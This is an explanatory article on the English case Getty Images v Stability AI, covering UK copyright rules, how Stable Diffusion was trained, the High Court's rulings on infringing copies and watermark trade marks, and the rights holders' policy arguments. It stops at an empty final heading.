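# Getty Images v Stability AI and the UK debate over AI training and copyright

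## Background: UK copyright law and how AI models are trained

*Getty Images v Stability AI* is an English court case about the use of copyright photographs to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Getty Images licenses photographs, video and illustrations to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. Stability AI makes Stable Diffusion, a model that produces pictures from written descriptions. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice rejected most of Getty's claims on 4 November 2025. It did not decide whether a developer may train a model on copyright works without permission. Getty had abandoned that claim shortly before closing submissions, accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, but the law firm Pinsent Masons observed in *Why Getty’s appeal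 won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* that the appeal will not settle every UK question about AI and copyright.

The case and the policy debate both depend on a few copyright rules and on which steps in making a model involve copying.

### What copyright protects

The main UK copyright statute is the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (CDPA). It covers original literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works (including photographs), as well as sound recordings, films and broadcasts. An author can transfer or license the rights, so the "rights holder" in these disputes is often a publisher, record label or picture agency rather than the person who made the work.

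Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts, methods or concepts. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), laid before Parliament on 18 March 2026, gives the example of a news article. A second journalist may report the same facts, but may not take the first journalist's creative choice of words. For the same reason, copyright does not protect style, at least where style means a general manner of working. Other photographers may adopt a photographer's liking for low evening light, which is closer to a method than to a particular expression. The distinction can be difficult to draw in practice. In the government's example of a cartoon mouse, the tail, ears and whiskers are generic, but the way the artist shapes and combines them is protected expression.

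Copyright also restricts only certain acts, which do not include reading a book or looking at a photograph. Section 16 of the CDPA gives the owner the exclusive right to copy the work, issue copies to the public, perform it in public and communicate it to the public, which includes putting it online. These rights apply to "any substantial part" of the work as well as the whole, whether someone does the act directly or indirectly.

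Copying has a very wide meaning. Under section 17, it means reproducing a work in any material form, including storing it electronically in any medium. Copies count even if they are transient or incidental to some other use of the work. In *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case that the High Court discussed at length, the judge held that a memory chip was an infringing copy even though it contained the copied data for only a fraction of a second. Copyright applies to machine training because of this broad definition. Unlike a person, who can study photographs without doing any restricted act, a computer must copy each one into memory before processing it.

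### Primary infringement, secondary infringement and territory

A person commits primary infringement by doing a restricted act, such as copying, in the UK without permission. They are liable even if they neither knew of the infringement nor intended it, according to MyLawyer's lay guide *Copyright infringement*.

A person commits secondary infringement under sections 22 and 23 by importing an "infringing copy" into the UK other than for private and domestic use, or by possessing it in the course of a business, selling it or distributing it. Unlike primary infringement, this requires the person to know, or have reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy.

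Under section 27, an article is an "infringing copy" if making it infringed copyright, or if it was imported and making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Suppose a factory presses unlicensed film discs in a foreign country whose law allows it. The factory does not infringe UK copyright, but a trader who knowingly imports the discs for sale does. In its surviving copyright claim, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy in the same way as the discs. The High Court rejected this argument because, on the evidence, the model had never contained a copy of any Getty work.

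Getty needed to argue secondary infringement because copyright is territorial, meaning that the law of the country where the copying takes place governs it, whatever the developer's nationality. Stability is a UK-registered company with developers in the UK, but *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law*, by the legal academic Luke McDonagh, explains that the claim over training failed because the computers used were outside the country. The judge made no formal finding on where the training happened. Stability had always maintained that it happened abroad, Getty stopped contesting the point, and nobody asked for a declaration. Large AI firms told the government that they also train their general-purpose models outside the UK, usually in the United States.

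### How developers make an image model

The evidence in the Getty case shows in unusual detail how developers build such a model, and most of what follows comes from the High Court judgment.

LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg, created the LAION-5B dataset by filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with descriptive captions. Published in March 2022, LAION-5B contains 5.85 billion pairs, each consisting of an image's web address and its caption. LAION then filtered the dataset into smaller subsets, for instance of high-resolution or visually appealing images, and all versions of Stable Diffusion were trained using such subsets. Stability accepted that at least some of the links led to images on Getty's websites.

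A published list of this kind does not contain the images, but Common Crawl hosts copies of the pages it collects, and the UK government considers that anyone who assembles a training dataset in the UK is likely to make copies in the process. Publishing links raises the separate legal question of whether the links make the works available to a "new public" that would not otherwise have had access to them.

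The developer's computers then download the image at each address and store it, a step engineers call materialisation. According to Stability, the files went onto Amazon's cloud storage. All of LAION-5B would take up about 220 terabytes. This step is the clearest act of copying in the process, because it leaves the developer with a complete and lasting copy of every picture. If the download happens in the UK, it infringes copyright unless the developer has a licence or can rely on an exception.

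Developers then clean the data by removing duplicates, filtering out explicit or low-quality material and standardising image sizes. They may make further copies in the process. During training, the system retrieves images from storage and copies them into the memory of the graphics processors that do the computing. Section 17 covers these copies even though they are temporary.

Stable Diffusion works on compressed versions of images rather than directly on their pixels. A separate network, called an autoencoder, first converts each image into a representation in latent space, which keeps the image's main features and discards much of the detail. This representation is also a copy if it retains enough of the original creative expression. For example, a heavily compressed picture of the cartoon mouse is still a copy if the artist's distinctive shapes remain. Whether latent representations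 retain enough to count as copies is debated.

The network learns to remove noise from images. The system adds a random amount of noise, or visual static, to the compressed image and gives the network the noisy version with the caption. The network estimates the noise. Since the system added the noise itself, it can measure how far off the estimate is. It then adjusts the model weights, the numbers that determine what the network produces, to reduce the error.

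The system pools the corrections from a batch of images, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this with new batches until it has gone through the whole dataset, sometimes more than once. The weights start as random values, and any single picture has only a limited influence on them because its correction is combined with those from the rest of its batch. Where many pictures share a pattern, such as how brickwork looks or what the word "beach" tends to accompany, their corrections shift the weights consistently in one direction.

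The finished weights cannot, in general, contain copies of all the training pictures. Professor Brox, an expert witness whose evidence on this point went unchallenged, compared the 220 terabytes of LAION-5B with the 3.44 gigabytes of weights in the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a file some 64,000 times smaller. The comparison slightly favours Stability, because the model was trained on subsets of the collection. But even those subsets held around 3 billion image-text pairs, which leaves little more than one byte of weights per picture. This average does not rule out copies of individual images. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical versions of some training images, known as memorisation, and that the most likely cause is repetition of the same image in the training data. Copying at this step is therefore possible but contested, and it may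 vary from one work to the next.

The last stage is releasing the model. In August 2022, the weights for the first public versions of Stable Diffusion became available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, where users in the UK and elsewhere could download them. Stability also offered the model through DreamStudio, an online service that ran on computers outside the UK, so users received pictures without possessing the weights. Downloading the weights copies the model, but it copies a photograph only if the model contains that photograph in some form.

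A released model no longer needs its training data. To make a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the user's description. If the picture reproduces a substantial part of somebody's work, it can infringe copyright whether or not the training was lawful.

Many firms also take a finished model and train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, a practice called fine-tuning. They have to acquire, store and process the new dataset, which involves more copying. The UK government notes that training in the UK is often of this kind, and that the start-ups and researchers who do it are less able to move the work abroad.

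### The two exceptions that developers cite

UK law has no general exception for commercial AI training. Developers who argue they may train in the UK without a licence have pointed to two narrower provisions.

The first is section 28A of the CDPA, in force since October 2003, which permits certain temporary copies. Such a copy must be transient or incidental, form an integral and essential part of a technological process, and have no independent economic significance. Its sole purpose must be to enable either the transmission of a work across a network by an intermediary or "a lawful use of the work". The exception does not cover computer programs or databases. It usually applies to the ordinary running of the internet. The best-known UK case, *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd*, concerned the copies that a computer makes while its user browses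 web pages (discussed in Stickler and Hopkins, 2013).

The fleeting copies in a graphics processor's memory come closest to meeting these conditions. A developer could argue that analysing a work is not a restricted act and is therefore a lawful use. A rights holder could reply that copies used to build a commercial product have an economic significance of their own. The downloaded dataset is much harder for the developer to defend, because files kept in cloud storage for repeated retrieval are difficult to describe as temporary.

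Section 29A, a text-and-data-mining exception dating from 2014, allows people to copy works for automated analysis without the owner's permission. It covers stored copies, but the person must already have lawful access to the work, and the analysis must be solely for non-commercial research. The copy must carry an acknowledgement of its source unless that is impossible. Nobody may pass the copy to another person or use it for anything else without the owner's permission. If these conditions are met, a contract term that forbids the copying is unenforceable.

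The main limit on the section 29A exception is that the research must be non-commercial. The University of Sheffield tells its researchers in *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* that this excludes any directly or indirectly profit-making purpose. Research at a university or charity does not automatically qualify. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains in *Fair dealing v fair use*, when discussing a related research exception, that the test is the nature of the research and not the type of organisation. The distinction can be hard to apply to a model like Stable Diffusion, which grew out of academic work in Munich and Heidelberg and reached the public with computing power from a private company. Section 29A restricts what may be done with the copies, but it contains no express rule about a model that researchers have trained on them.

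Sources disagree about how much uncertainty this leaves. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which opened its consultation, said that copying works to train a model requires a licence unless an exception applies, but also that the application of the law to AI training was "disputed". The law firm Linklaters, in *UK government proposes copyright and AI reform mirroring EU approach*, took the firmer view that there was no defence to unauthorised copying for data mining. That is slightly too broad, given section 29A, but it seems close to right for a company that downloads a large dataset in the UK to build a commercial product.

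UK copyright law has a list of specific exceptions, each with its own conditions, while the United States has an open-ended defence of fair use, which courts apply case by case. US courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it transforms the original; the nature of the work; how much of it the user took; and the effect on the market for the work. This flexibility appeals to developers, but it doesn't guarantee that a court will find their use fair. By March 2026 more than 70 AI copyright cases had reportedly begun in US courts.

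In September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against an AI developer in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had trained a legal search engine on material derived from the editorial summaries in Westlaw, a legal database it meant to compete with. Because Ross's product retrieved passages from existing judgments and generated no new text, the ruling is only an indirect guide to how a court would treat a model like Stable Diffusion.

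### The four options in the 2024 consultation

The government's consultation on copyright and AI ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and set out four options, numbered 0 to 3. The options differ mainly in who has to act first when a developer wants to train a commercial model in the UK.

| Option | What the developer needs | What the rights holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | A licence, unless an existing exception applies | Refuse, or charge for a licence |
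| 1: licensing in all cases | A licence every time | Refuse, or charge for a licence, under a strengthened law |
| 2: a broad exception | No licence | Neither refuse nor charge for use within the exception |
| 3: an exception with opt-out and transparency | No licence, provided that the developer has lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out | Opt out, and then refuse or charge |

Under option 3, an opt-out would be an express reservation of rights, usually in a form that software can read. According to the law firm Simkins in *Copyright and AI*, commercial mining would become lawful if the developer had lawful access to the works, for example online, and the rights holder had not reserved the rights. The transparency measures would require developers to disclose what they had trained on and how they had acquired it. The government said the measures could come into operation once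 effective, proportionate and accessible technology for reserving rights was in place, and acknowledged that existing tools fell short.

International treaties limit how Parliament could draft either exception. Under their three-step test, an exception must apply only to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. The government preferred Option 3, which resembled the rule already in force in the European Union, until it withdrew that preference in March 2026.

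## What the High Court decided and what it left open

### How the case shrank before judgment

Getty issued its claim on 16 January 2023 and served the details on 12 May 2023. According to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the case then covered primary and secondary copyright infringement, database right, registered trade marks and passing off. Database right protects the investment in assembling a collection of data. The law of passing off bars traders from misrepresenting their goods or services as another's, or as connected with another's.

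The primary infringement claim had two parts. In the "training and development" claim, Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its pictures to build Stable Diffusion. In the "outputs" claim, it alleged that some of the pictures the model generated infringed copyright in Getty's works.

In July 2023 Stability asked the High Court to dispose of the training claim and the secondary infringement claim without a trial. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused. One of Stability's arguments was that "article" in the copyright statute covers only physical objects. She left that point for trial, where she could hear full argument and make findings of fact (paras 54–55).

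The size of Getty's catalogue also caused difficulty. Getty estimated that more than 50,000 photographers and other contributors owned copyright in works that it licensed exclusively. At first one of them, the photographer Thomas Barwick's company, sued on behalf of all the others. Stability successfully challenged this in January 2025, but the High Court allowed Getty to continue without adding each photographer to the case (paras 59–60). To keep the trial manageable, the two sides argued over samples of 28 works and 14 licence agreements.

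The trial ran from 9 to 30 June 2025. The judge heard 19 witnesses and started with a list of 57 issues, many of which soon fell away. According to Stability's solicitors, Getty had already dropped an allegation about the "final training" of the model in the UK before the trial began (para 87). Shortly before closing submissions, it abandoned three whole claims, and the High Court recorded a different reason for each (para 9):

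- **Training and development.** Getty had no evidence of training in the UK, which is hard for a claimant to obtain because the developer holds most of it.
- **Outputs.** Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced infringing pictures. Getty had therefore substantially achieved what it could have won on this claim.
- **Database right.** This claim depended on the other two and could not survive without them.

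The judge therefore did not reject any of these claims on its legal merits. She noted that a court can decide only the issues that remain before it, in what she called a "diminished" case (para 13). The law firm Wiggin (2025) observed that anticipation of the judgment had faded as the main question about training was no longer at issue. According to Chambers, English courts have yet to address primary infringement by an AI developer.

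### Why the model was not an infringing copy

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on section 27(3) of the CDPA, under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that nobody could have made the weights of Stable Diffusion without downloading and storing Getty's photographs, which would have been infringement if done in the UK. On this argument, the weights were infringing copies even if they contained none of the photographs, and they were imported whenever somebody in the UK downloaded them.

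Stability responded that an "article" must be a physical object, which a file sent over the internet is not. The High Court rejected that argument but accepted Stability's other argument, that an infringing copy must actually be a copy.

**An article can be intangible.** The CDPA does not define "article". Getty pointed to newspaper articles and articles of a constitution, while Stability cited a legal dictionary listing statutes that use the word for a physical thing. The judge thought the word's meaning depended on its context (para 569). Sections 22 and 23 refer to "an article which is … an infringing copy", so she asked whether an infringing copy could be intangible. Under section 17, copying includes storage "in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but the words are broad enough to cover cloud storage.

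She relied here on the "always speaking" principle, under which courts normally read a statute in the light of later changes, including new technology. The Supreme Court had restated it in 2023 in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs*. She also drew support from *Austro-Mechana v Strato*, a European ruling that saving a work in cloud storage reproduces it (para 582). Stability objected that nobody can "import" or "possess" something intangible. The judge gave little weight to its authorities, because the one on importing concerned a shipment of shoes and those on possession came from other areas of law (para 585). She added that if Stability were right, authors would lose protection whenever a copy was electronic and people dealt with it electronically (para 590).

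**An infringing copy must have contained a copy at some time.** Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie said in that case that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made", and that the definition did not require the article to keep the copy. Getty took this to mean that only how an article was made mattered.

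The High Court read the passage differently. The chip was an infringing copy only while it held Sony's data (paras 597–598). An article need not continue to contain a copy, but the word "continue" implies that it once did (para 600). The judge also cited a pensions case, *G4S v G4S Trustees*, for the principle that the ordinary meaning of the words in a phrase still helps to explain Parliament's definition of it. An "infringing copy" therefore had to be a copy, even though section 27 refers to an article's "making".

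*Sony v Ball* does not settle either point by itself. Nobody in that case disputed that the chip was an article or that it had held a copy. Mr Justice Laddie did not have to consider an object that was made using copies but had never held one.

The claim failed because the High Court found that the model's weights had never contained a copy of Getty's photographs. Training on the photographs had altered the weights, but in the court's view the finished weights were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training and had never stored any of the works (para 600).

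The hardest part of this reasoning is the meaning of "making". Getty's reading fits the wording of section 27(3), under which the test is whether making the article would have infringed copyright, and making these weights did involve copying. The judge said that "making" an intangible article means producing the final record of the information, not the whole process of working that information out (para 601). On her view, the copying took place in the process leading up to the making of the weights and was legally separate from it.

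Getty's counsel, Lindsay Lane KC, warned that developers could then do their copying abroad and bring the benefits into the UK. The judge replied that Parliament had aimed the secondary infringement rules at dealings in infringing copies, and that the model was not an infringing copy (para 602). Pinsent Masons reported that Getty has since asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable.

### What rested on evidence and what on Getty's concession

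The High Court's conclusion that the weights never contained a copy is narrower than it may look, and it rested partly on technical evidence. Both experts, Professor Hany Farid for Getty and Professor Thomas Brox for Stability, agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of billions of training images. The court also accepted Professor Brox's comparison of file sizes (paras 554–555).

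That evidence does not rule out memorisation of individual pictures, but Getty did not argue that the weights contained any of its works, and it offered no evidence that the model had memorised one (para 559). Getty thought it did not need to do either, because its argument was about how the weights were made. The High Court could therefore treat it as "common ground" that the weights did not store the visual information in Getty's works (para 592).

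A claimant who could show that a particular photograph can be recovered from a model's weights would have a different case from the one the judge heard. Evidence of memorisation in other models could matter a great deal to that claim. The judge's first step would also help the claimant, because it removes the objection that weights are not a physical object.

The parties agreed that training had involved storing copies of the works. For the purposes of the case, Stability did not dispute that 17 identified works were used to train version 1.4, the 2.x versions and the later SD XL versions (para 58).

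In case a higher court disagreed with her on the law, the judge also found that Stability had the knowledge required for secondary infringement if Getty's reading of the law was correct. Stability knew that copyright protected works of this kind, that its training data came from the open web without the owners' consent, and that some of the pictures bore Getty's watermark (para 606). The judge quoted an internal chat from June 2022 in which staff discussed a possible "PR/legal fight" and predicted "a ton of noise" whether or not the company was legally in the clear (para 607). An agreed document that the parties supplied after the trial indicated that Stability would admit knowledge if Getty's interpretation prevailed (para 609). Its defence therefore depended heavily on the meaning of "infringing copy".

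The release of versions 1.1 to 1.4, which included the first public downloads of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, could not support the copyright claim against Stability in any event. Stability paid for the computing power behind these models, announced their release and linked to the download pages. But CompVis, the academic research group behind the underlying design, published the weights on its own pages, under a licence that named two researchers "and contributors" as the copyright owners. The High Court found that Stability was not directly liable for that release (para 131), and Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability and CompVis were jointly liable (para 107).

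### The watermarks

Getty won only on trade marks. Pictures on its websites carry a watermark, a translucent grey banner with the name Getty Images or iStock, and customers must buy a licence to get a clean version. Some of the training pictures had these banners, so Stable Diffusion learned the banner like any other common visual pattern and sometimes added a version of it to new pictures.

Getty relied on three registered marks for "Getty Images" and two for "iStock", and on three parts of section 10 of the Trade Marks Act 1994. Section 10(1) covers a sign identical to the registered mark, used for identical goods or services. Section 10(2) covers similar signs or similar goods and services where there is a likelihood of confusion. Section 10(3) protects a mark with a reputation against uses that unfairly exploit or damage it.

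First, Getty had to show that each version of the model had probably produced at least one watermark of each brand for a user in the UK (para 136). This was a low bar, partly because Stability did not plead that a handful of cases would be too trivial to matter. Getty's evidence included experiments in which its solicitors and Professor Farid entered prompts designed to produce watermarks. Many of these prompts were long captions copied from Getty's websites or reworded by ChatGPT. The High Court disregarded them because there was no evidence that real users typed such prompts (para 218). It accepted the results of prompts containing "vector art" or "news photo" because ordinary users had obtained watermarks with the same words.

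The evidence also included pictures from real users. One person asked for a photo of two girls hugging and got an image with a Getty watermark. Another asked for a Japanese temple garden and complained that half the results had something like the Getty stamp. Stability conceded that the version 1 models had produced a "non-trivial" number of watermarks. The table shows where the High Court found that at least one UK user had probably seen a watermark (paras 234–255).

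| Version of Stable Diffusion | Getty Images watermark | iStock watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4, through Stability's own online services | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Yes | No |
| SD XL | No | No |
| 1.6 | No | No |

For the two most recent models, SD XL and version 1.6, the judge found "not one jot of evidence" of watermarks in real use in the UK (para 248). In internal messages from March 2023, Stability's staff treated watermarks as an obstacle to launching SD XL and were working to remove them from the training data. In its main watermark experiments, Getty made 2,600 attempts to generate watermarks with these two models, all without success. A separate set of experiments produced four watermarks, but the judge did not consider the prompts realistic.

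Getty might have found better evidence among the more than 243 million pictures Stability held that users had generated with its DreamStudio service. Stability's lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive. Getty did not press for them, and the High Court held that Getty could not then complain about the gap in the evidence (para 253).

### Why the developer was responsible

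A company infringes a trade mark only if the company itself uses the sign in the course of trade. Stability argued that its users were the ones using the sign when they typed their prompts. It could point to European rulings that Google did not use a brand name by letting advertisers choose it, and that Amazon did not use one by storing perfume for another seller. In both cases, the company supplied a service that someone else used to display the sign or sell goods under it.

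The High Court thought Stability had done much more (paras 339–350). Stability had chosen the training data for version 2.0 onwards and could have filtered out the watermarked pictures. It had also taken responsibility for the version 1 models that it offered through its own services. Professor Farid contrasted Stable Diffusion with Adobe Photoshop, where the user places every pixel. A user of Stable Diffusion can write a more detailed prompt, but loses control over the result after pressing the button.

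Stability made its position harder to defend by arguing that nobody wants a watermark, because it makes the picture useless for most purposes. It is difficult to hold users responsible for something they did not ask for, do not want and cannot reliably prevent. The judge therefore held Stability responsible, even for models that users had downloaded and ran themselves, although it had less control over those. Terms of use that made users responsible for their pictures did not change this.

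The judge also had to decide whether consumers would see the watermark as a sign of a commercial connection. In October 2022 a US user had written to Getty about pictures with iStock watermarks, asking whether they were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. The judge treated this as a real example of someone inferring a connection (paras 394–397). More technical users often understood why the watermarks appeared, but the judge thought that even they might assume Getty had licensed its pictures for training.

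This reasoning could affect other claims about unwanted outputs, because it prevents a developer from automatically passing responsibility to whoever wrote the prompt. A court would not necessarily reach the same conclusion about a picture that infringes copyright. Liability would then depend on who copied the work, rather than on who used a sign in trade, as in trade mark law, and the judge did not have to decide the copyright question.

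### How limited the trade mark win was

Each generated watermark is slightly different, so the judge had to compare individual examples with the registered marks. The iStock examples were identical to the mark. The clearest Getty watermark from a real user, on the picture of the Japanese temple garden, appeared to read "imaiges". The High Court thought an average consumer might notice the extra letter, so the watermark was not identical to Getty's mark (para 415). A near-perfect Getty watermark on a picture of Barack Obama did not count, because Getty's team had produced it with a copied caption. After seeing the judgment in draft, Getty asked the judge to consider 17 more pictures. She refused, because Getty had made no submissions about them at trial (para 421).

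Getty succeeded under section 10(1) only for iStock. That success concerned products from 2022, because the only iStock watermarks that met the first test came from the version 1 models on Stability's own services. For the Getty Images name, Getty could succeed only under section 10(2), and Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reports a single infringing example.

The claim under section 10(3) failed completely. Getty argued that its name might appear on pornographic, violent or poor-quality pictures, but it could not show that this had harmed its reputation in real use or changed how consumers behaved. Stability had not gained an unfair advantage either, since watermarks made its pictures less useful (paras 534–538). The judge could not say how often infringement had occurred. According to the lawyer Oliver Fairhurst on the intellectual property blog IPKat,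 she found only "historic and extremely limited" infringement (quoted in Fairhurst, 2025).

The High Court did not decide the passing off claim. Getty had said the claim would succeed or fail with its trade mark claim. The judge was less sure, because passing off may not cover confusion that arises only after a customer has chosen a product, and users see a watermark after signing up or downloading the model. Neither side had argued the point properly, and neither took up her invitation to do so after seeing the draft judgment. Because Getty had partly won on trade marks, she thought passing off would add nothing (paras 541–542).

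### One photograph, four situations

To see the effect of the copyright ruling, suppose a photographer takes a picture of a football match, Getty licenses it, and a developer includes it in the training data for an image model without permission.

**The developer trains the model in the UK.** It downloads the photograph to a server in Manchester, which is copying under section 17. Whether this is lawful depends on the exceptions in the CDPA. The High Court did not decide the question because Getty had abandoned the training claim. The judge did hold that an article must be a copy to count as an infringing copy under either section 27(2), which covers articles whose making infringed copyright, or section 27(3), which covers imports (para 601). On that reasoning, if the weights never contained the photograph, they are not an infringing copy even though the developer made them in Manchester,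 and the photographer would have to sue over the copying during training.

If a developer trains a model on a server in Virginia, US law governs the copying, and the ruling did not change that. Getty had also sued Stability's parent company in the United States, and a court there could consider acts that took place in the US.

**A designer in Leeds downloads the model's weights from Hugging Face and runs the model on her own computer.** The High Court held that such a download can count as importing an article, and that the developer need not be the importer for the purposes of section 27(3) (para 604). It also found that there had been many UK downloads of versions 2.x and SD XL, perhaps millions, and that Stability had distributed those models in the course of business. But there is no secondary infringement if the weights never contained the photograph, though there could be if they did.

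The judge included version 1.6 among the models that Stability had distributed through Hugging Face, although she had said earlier that its weights had not been published (paras 45 and 604). This inconsistency did not affect the result.

When someone in the UK uses an image generator hosted abroad, the model's weights stay on the foreign server. Getty accepted that using DreamStudio in this way involved no import. The High Court went further, saying that providing software remotely could never amount to secondary infringement, whatever "infringing copy" means (para 604). If two people in the UK use the same model, one by downloading its weights and the other through a website hosted abroad, only the first would have an article in the UK to which sections 22 and 23 could apply. A developer worried about those sections could keep its weights on foreign servers and sell access to them.

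The ruling leaves open what happens if the hosted model sends back a recognisable copy of the football photograph. A court would have to decide whether the developer or the designer made the copy, and whether the copying took place in the UK or abroad. Getty's claim about outputs might have tested those questions, but the judge did not decide them. On trade marks, the judge held Stability responsible for iStock watermarks even though the services that produced them ran on computers outside the UK.

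## The rights holders' case: permission, payment and no advantage from training abroad

### Reactions to the ruling

Getty Images (2025) presented the judgment as a partial victory. In a statement the same day, it called the trade mark finding a significant win for owners of intellectual property, because the judge had held the model's provider, rather than its users, responsible for the watermarks. It also welcomed her view that an intangible article can be an infringing copy, and her finding that Stability had trained on Getty's pictures, wherever the training took place. Getty planned to use the findings of fact in its US case. It said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single developer, and it urged governments to make developers disclose more about their training data.

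Stability did not dispute, for the purposes of the case, that it had used identified Getty works in training. The court accepted that an "article" can be intangible, but Getty's copyright claim still failed.

Publishers emphasised how little the court had decided. Catriona MacLeod Stevenson, general counsel of the Publishers Association, said the case "fell down on insufficient evidence rather than fundamental legal principle", as quoted in SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025). That fairly describes the abandoned training claim, but the claim about importing the model failed on a point of law, because the judge rejected Getty's reading of "infringing copy".

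The music trade publication Complete Music Update quoted Nick Eziefula, a lawyer at Simkins, who expected the decision to frustrate many in the creative industries. He also saw a growing gap between old copyright law and new technology.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee happened to open an inquiry into AI and copyright on the afternoon of the ruling. Its first witnesses were the heads of UK Music, the Association of Photographers, the Society of Authors and the News Media Association. They had come to discuss the wider dispute rather than the judgment. The transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), shows what each body wanted at the time.

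A month later the committee heard from Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability employee who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights. He said Stability "would almost certainly have lost" if the court had ruled on training in the UK, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* of 2 December 2025. That is a campaigner's opinion, but it is close to Linklaters' view that unauthorised copying for data mining has no defence in UK law.

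### The argument

The rights holders' case combines five claims:

1. Training copies whole works.
2. Copyright requires anyone who wants to copy a work to ask first.
3. The models' output competes with the works that developers copied.
4. A market in licences already exists, and a new exception would undercut it.
5. A developer should not escape the law by training on servers abroad.

The fullest statement of the rights holders' case is the Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (2025). The coalition has more than 70 members, including some AI businesses. SiliconANGLE (2024) listed Getty, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the Society of Authors and the record industry body BPI among its members.

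The coalition rejects the comparison developers often make between training and a person learning from a library book, arguing that nobody reads on the scale of a web scraper and that somebody paid for the library's copy. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association told the Lords committee that people who read a newspaper or hear a song in a shop have access on terms the owner has agreed, whereas AI developers have not established any such access.

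The usual reply is that learning from a work takes nothing from its owner. Lord Knight, a member of the committee, put to the witnesses a Silicon Valley investor's view that a problem arises only when a model reproduces somebody's work. The High Court's finding that Stable Diffusion's weights never held Getty's pictures gives this view some support. But the finding concerns the finished model, and the rights holders object mainly to the downloads that came before it.

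Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers told the committee, "Consent must come first." An exclusive right to copy means that the owner may refuse for any reason or none. Under an opt-out rule, a photographer who had never heard of a training dataset would be treated as having agreed to be in it. The coalition compares such a rule to making a record shop owner responsible for enforcing the law against theft. Getty had earlier told a Lords committee that opt-outs which let developers "ask for forgiveness later" were contrary to fundamental principle, according to Press Gazette.

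The Creators' Rights Alliance, whose member groups represent more than 500,000 people, said in a letter that these creators did not authorise anyone to use their works to train, develop or operate AI models unless they had specifically agreed a licence. The Alliance and the Society of Authors also wrote to more than 70 technology companies. Few replied, and most of those said they already had a lawful basis for using the material.

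Press Gazette reported that OpenAI has argued copyright law does not forbid training. A more modest reply is that copying has never always required consent, since the CDPA already lets people copy works for non-commercial research without asking. Rights holders then have to explain why commercial training should not have an exception too.

Rights holders say the copying helps to build a substitute for their work. Doran described a photographer who lost a commission to generative AI and was then asked which prompts would capture the photographer's style. Anna Ganley of the Society of Authors said publishers now ask literary translators to correct machine translations, which pays less than translating from scratch. In February 2025, 58% of the photographers who answered the association's survey said they had lost work to generative AI.

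Newton-Rex connected this to the three-step test in international copyright treaties, arguing that an exception unreasonably prejudices authors if it lets a company train a model on their work and then compete with them.

However, competing with a work does not by itself infringe copyright. Discussing US law, the think tank Brookings considered it a stretch to say that copyright protects existing books from other books on the same topic. Lord Knight also reminded Doran that copyright does not cover style. Rights holders therefore cannot establish infringement by showing harm to creators' income unless they also show copying, but that harm is relevant to whether Parliament should excuse the copying.

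Tom Kiehl of UK Music argued that copyright exceptions are for markets that have failed, and that the licensing market has not failed because rights holders are willing to sell. Newton-Rex counted at least 30 large deals between AI companies and rights holders before 2025. In one of them, Stability licensed 800,000 songs from an audio company in return for a share of revenue, though it had built its image models from scraped pictures.

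An exception would undercut this market because few companies would pay for permission they did not need. The prospect of one may already have discouraged licensing. Reema Selhi of DACS, which manages copyright for visual artists, said DACS had approached almost all the companies that make image generators, and many of them preferred to wait for the result of the government's consultation. Newton-Rex knew of investors who had turned down AI companies because those companies paid for training data and their rivals did not.

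Developers reply that they cannot feasibly license everything in a large dataset, and that any single work adds almost nothing to a model. The coalition answers that even small contributions should be paid for, just as an orchestra pays each violinist.

A more serious difficulty is that some of the deals are for access rather than permission. Ganley said that publishers had sold developers material that could not be scraped from the internet. DACS offered AI companies its bank of about 200,000 high-quality images and found no buyer. Selhi said this was because the companies could probably get such content free elsewhere. The deals show that developers will pay for data they cannot otherwise get, but they are weaker evidence that developers will pay for permission to use what is already online, at least while they see little risk in using it without permission.

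Meredith compared imported models trained abroad to products made with stolen parts. He could not imagine the law allowing any other supply chain in which goods are stolen in the UK, exported, built into something else and sold back to British customers. Another argument concerns fair competition. If the UK requires licences for training but lets in models trained without them, developers who stay and pay for licences are at a disadvantage to those who leave.

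The main reply is that copyright is territorial, and the copying may be lawful where it took place. Meredith's comparison holds only if the theft took place in the UK, which Getty could not show.

### What they ask for

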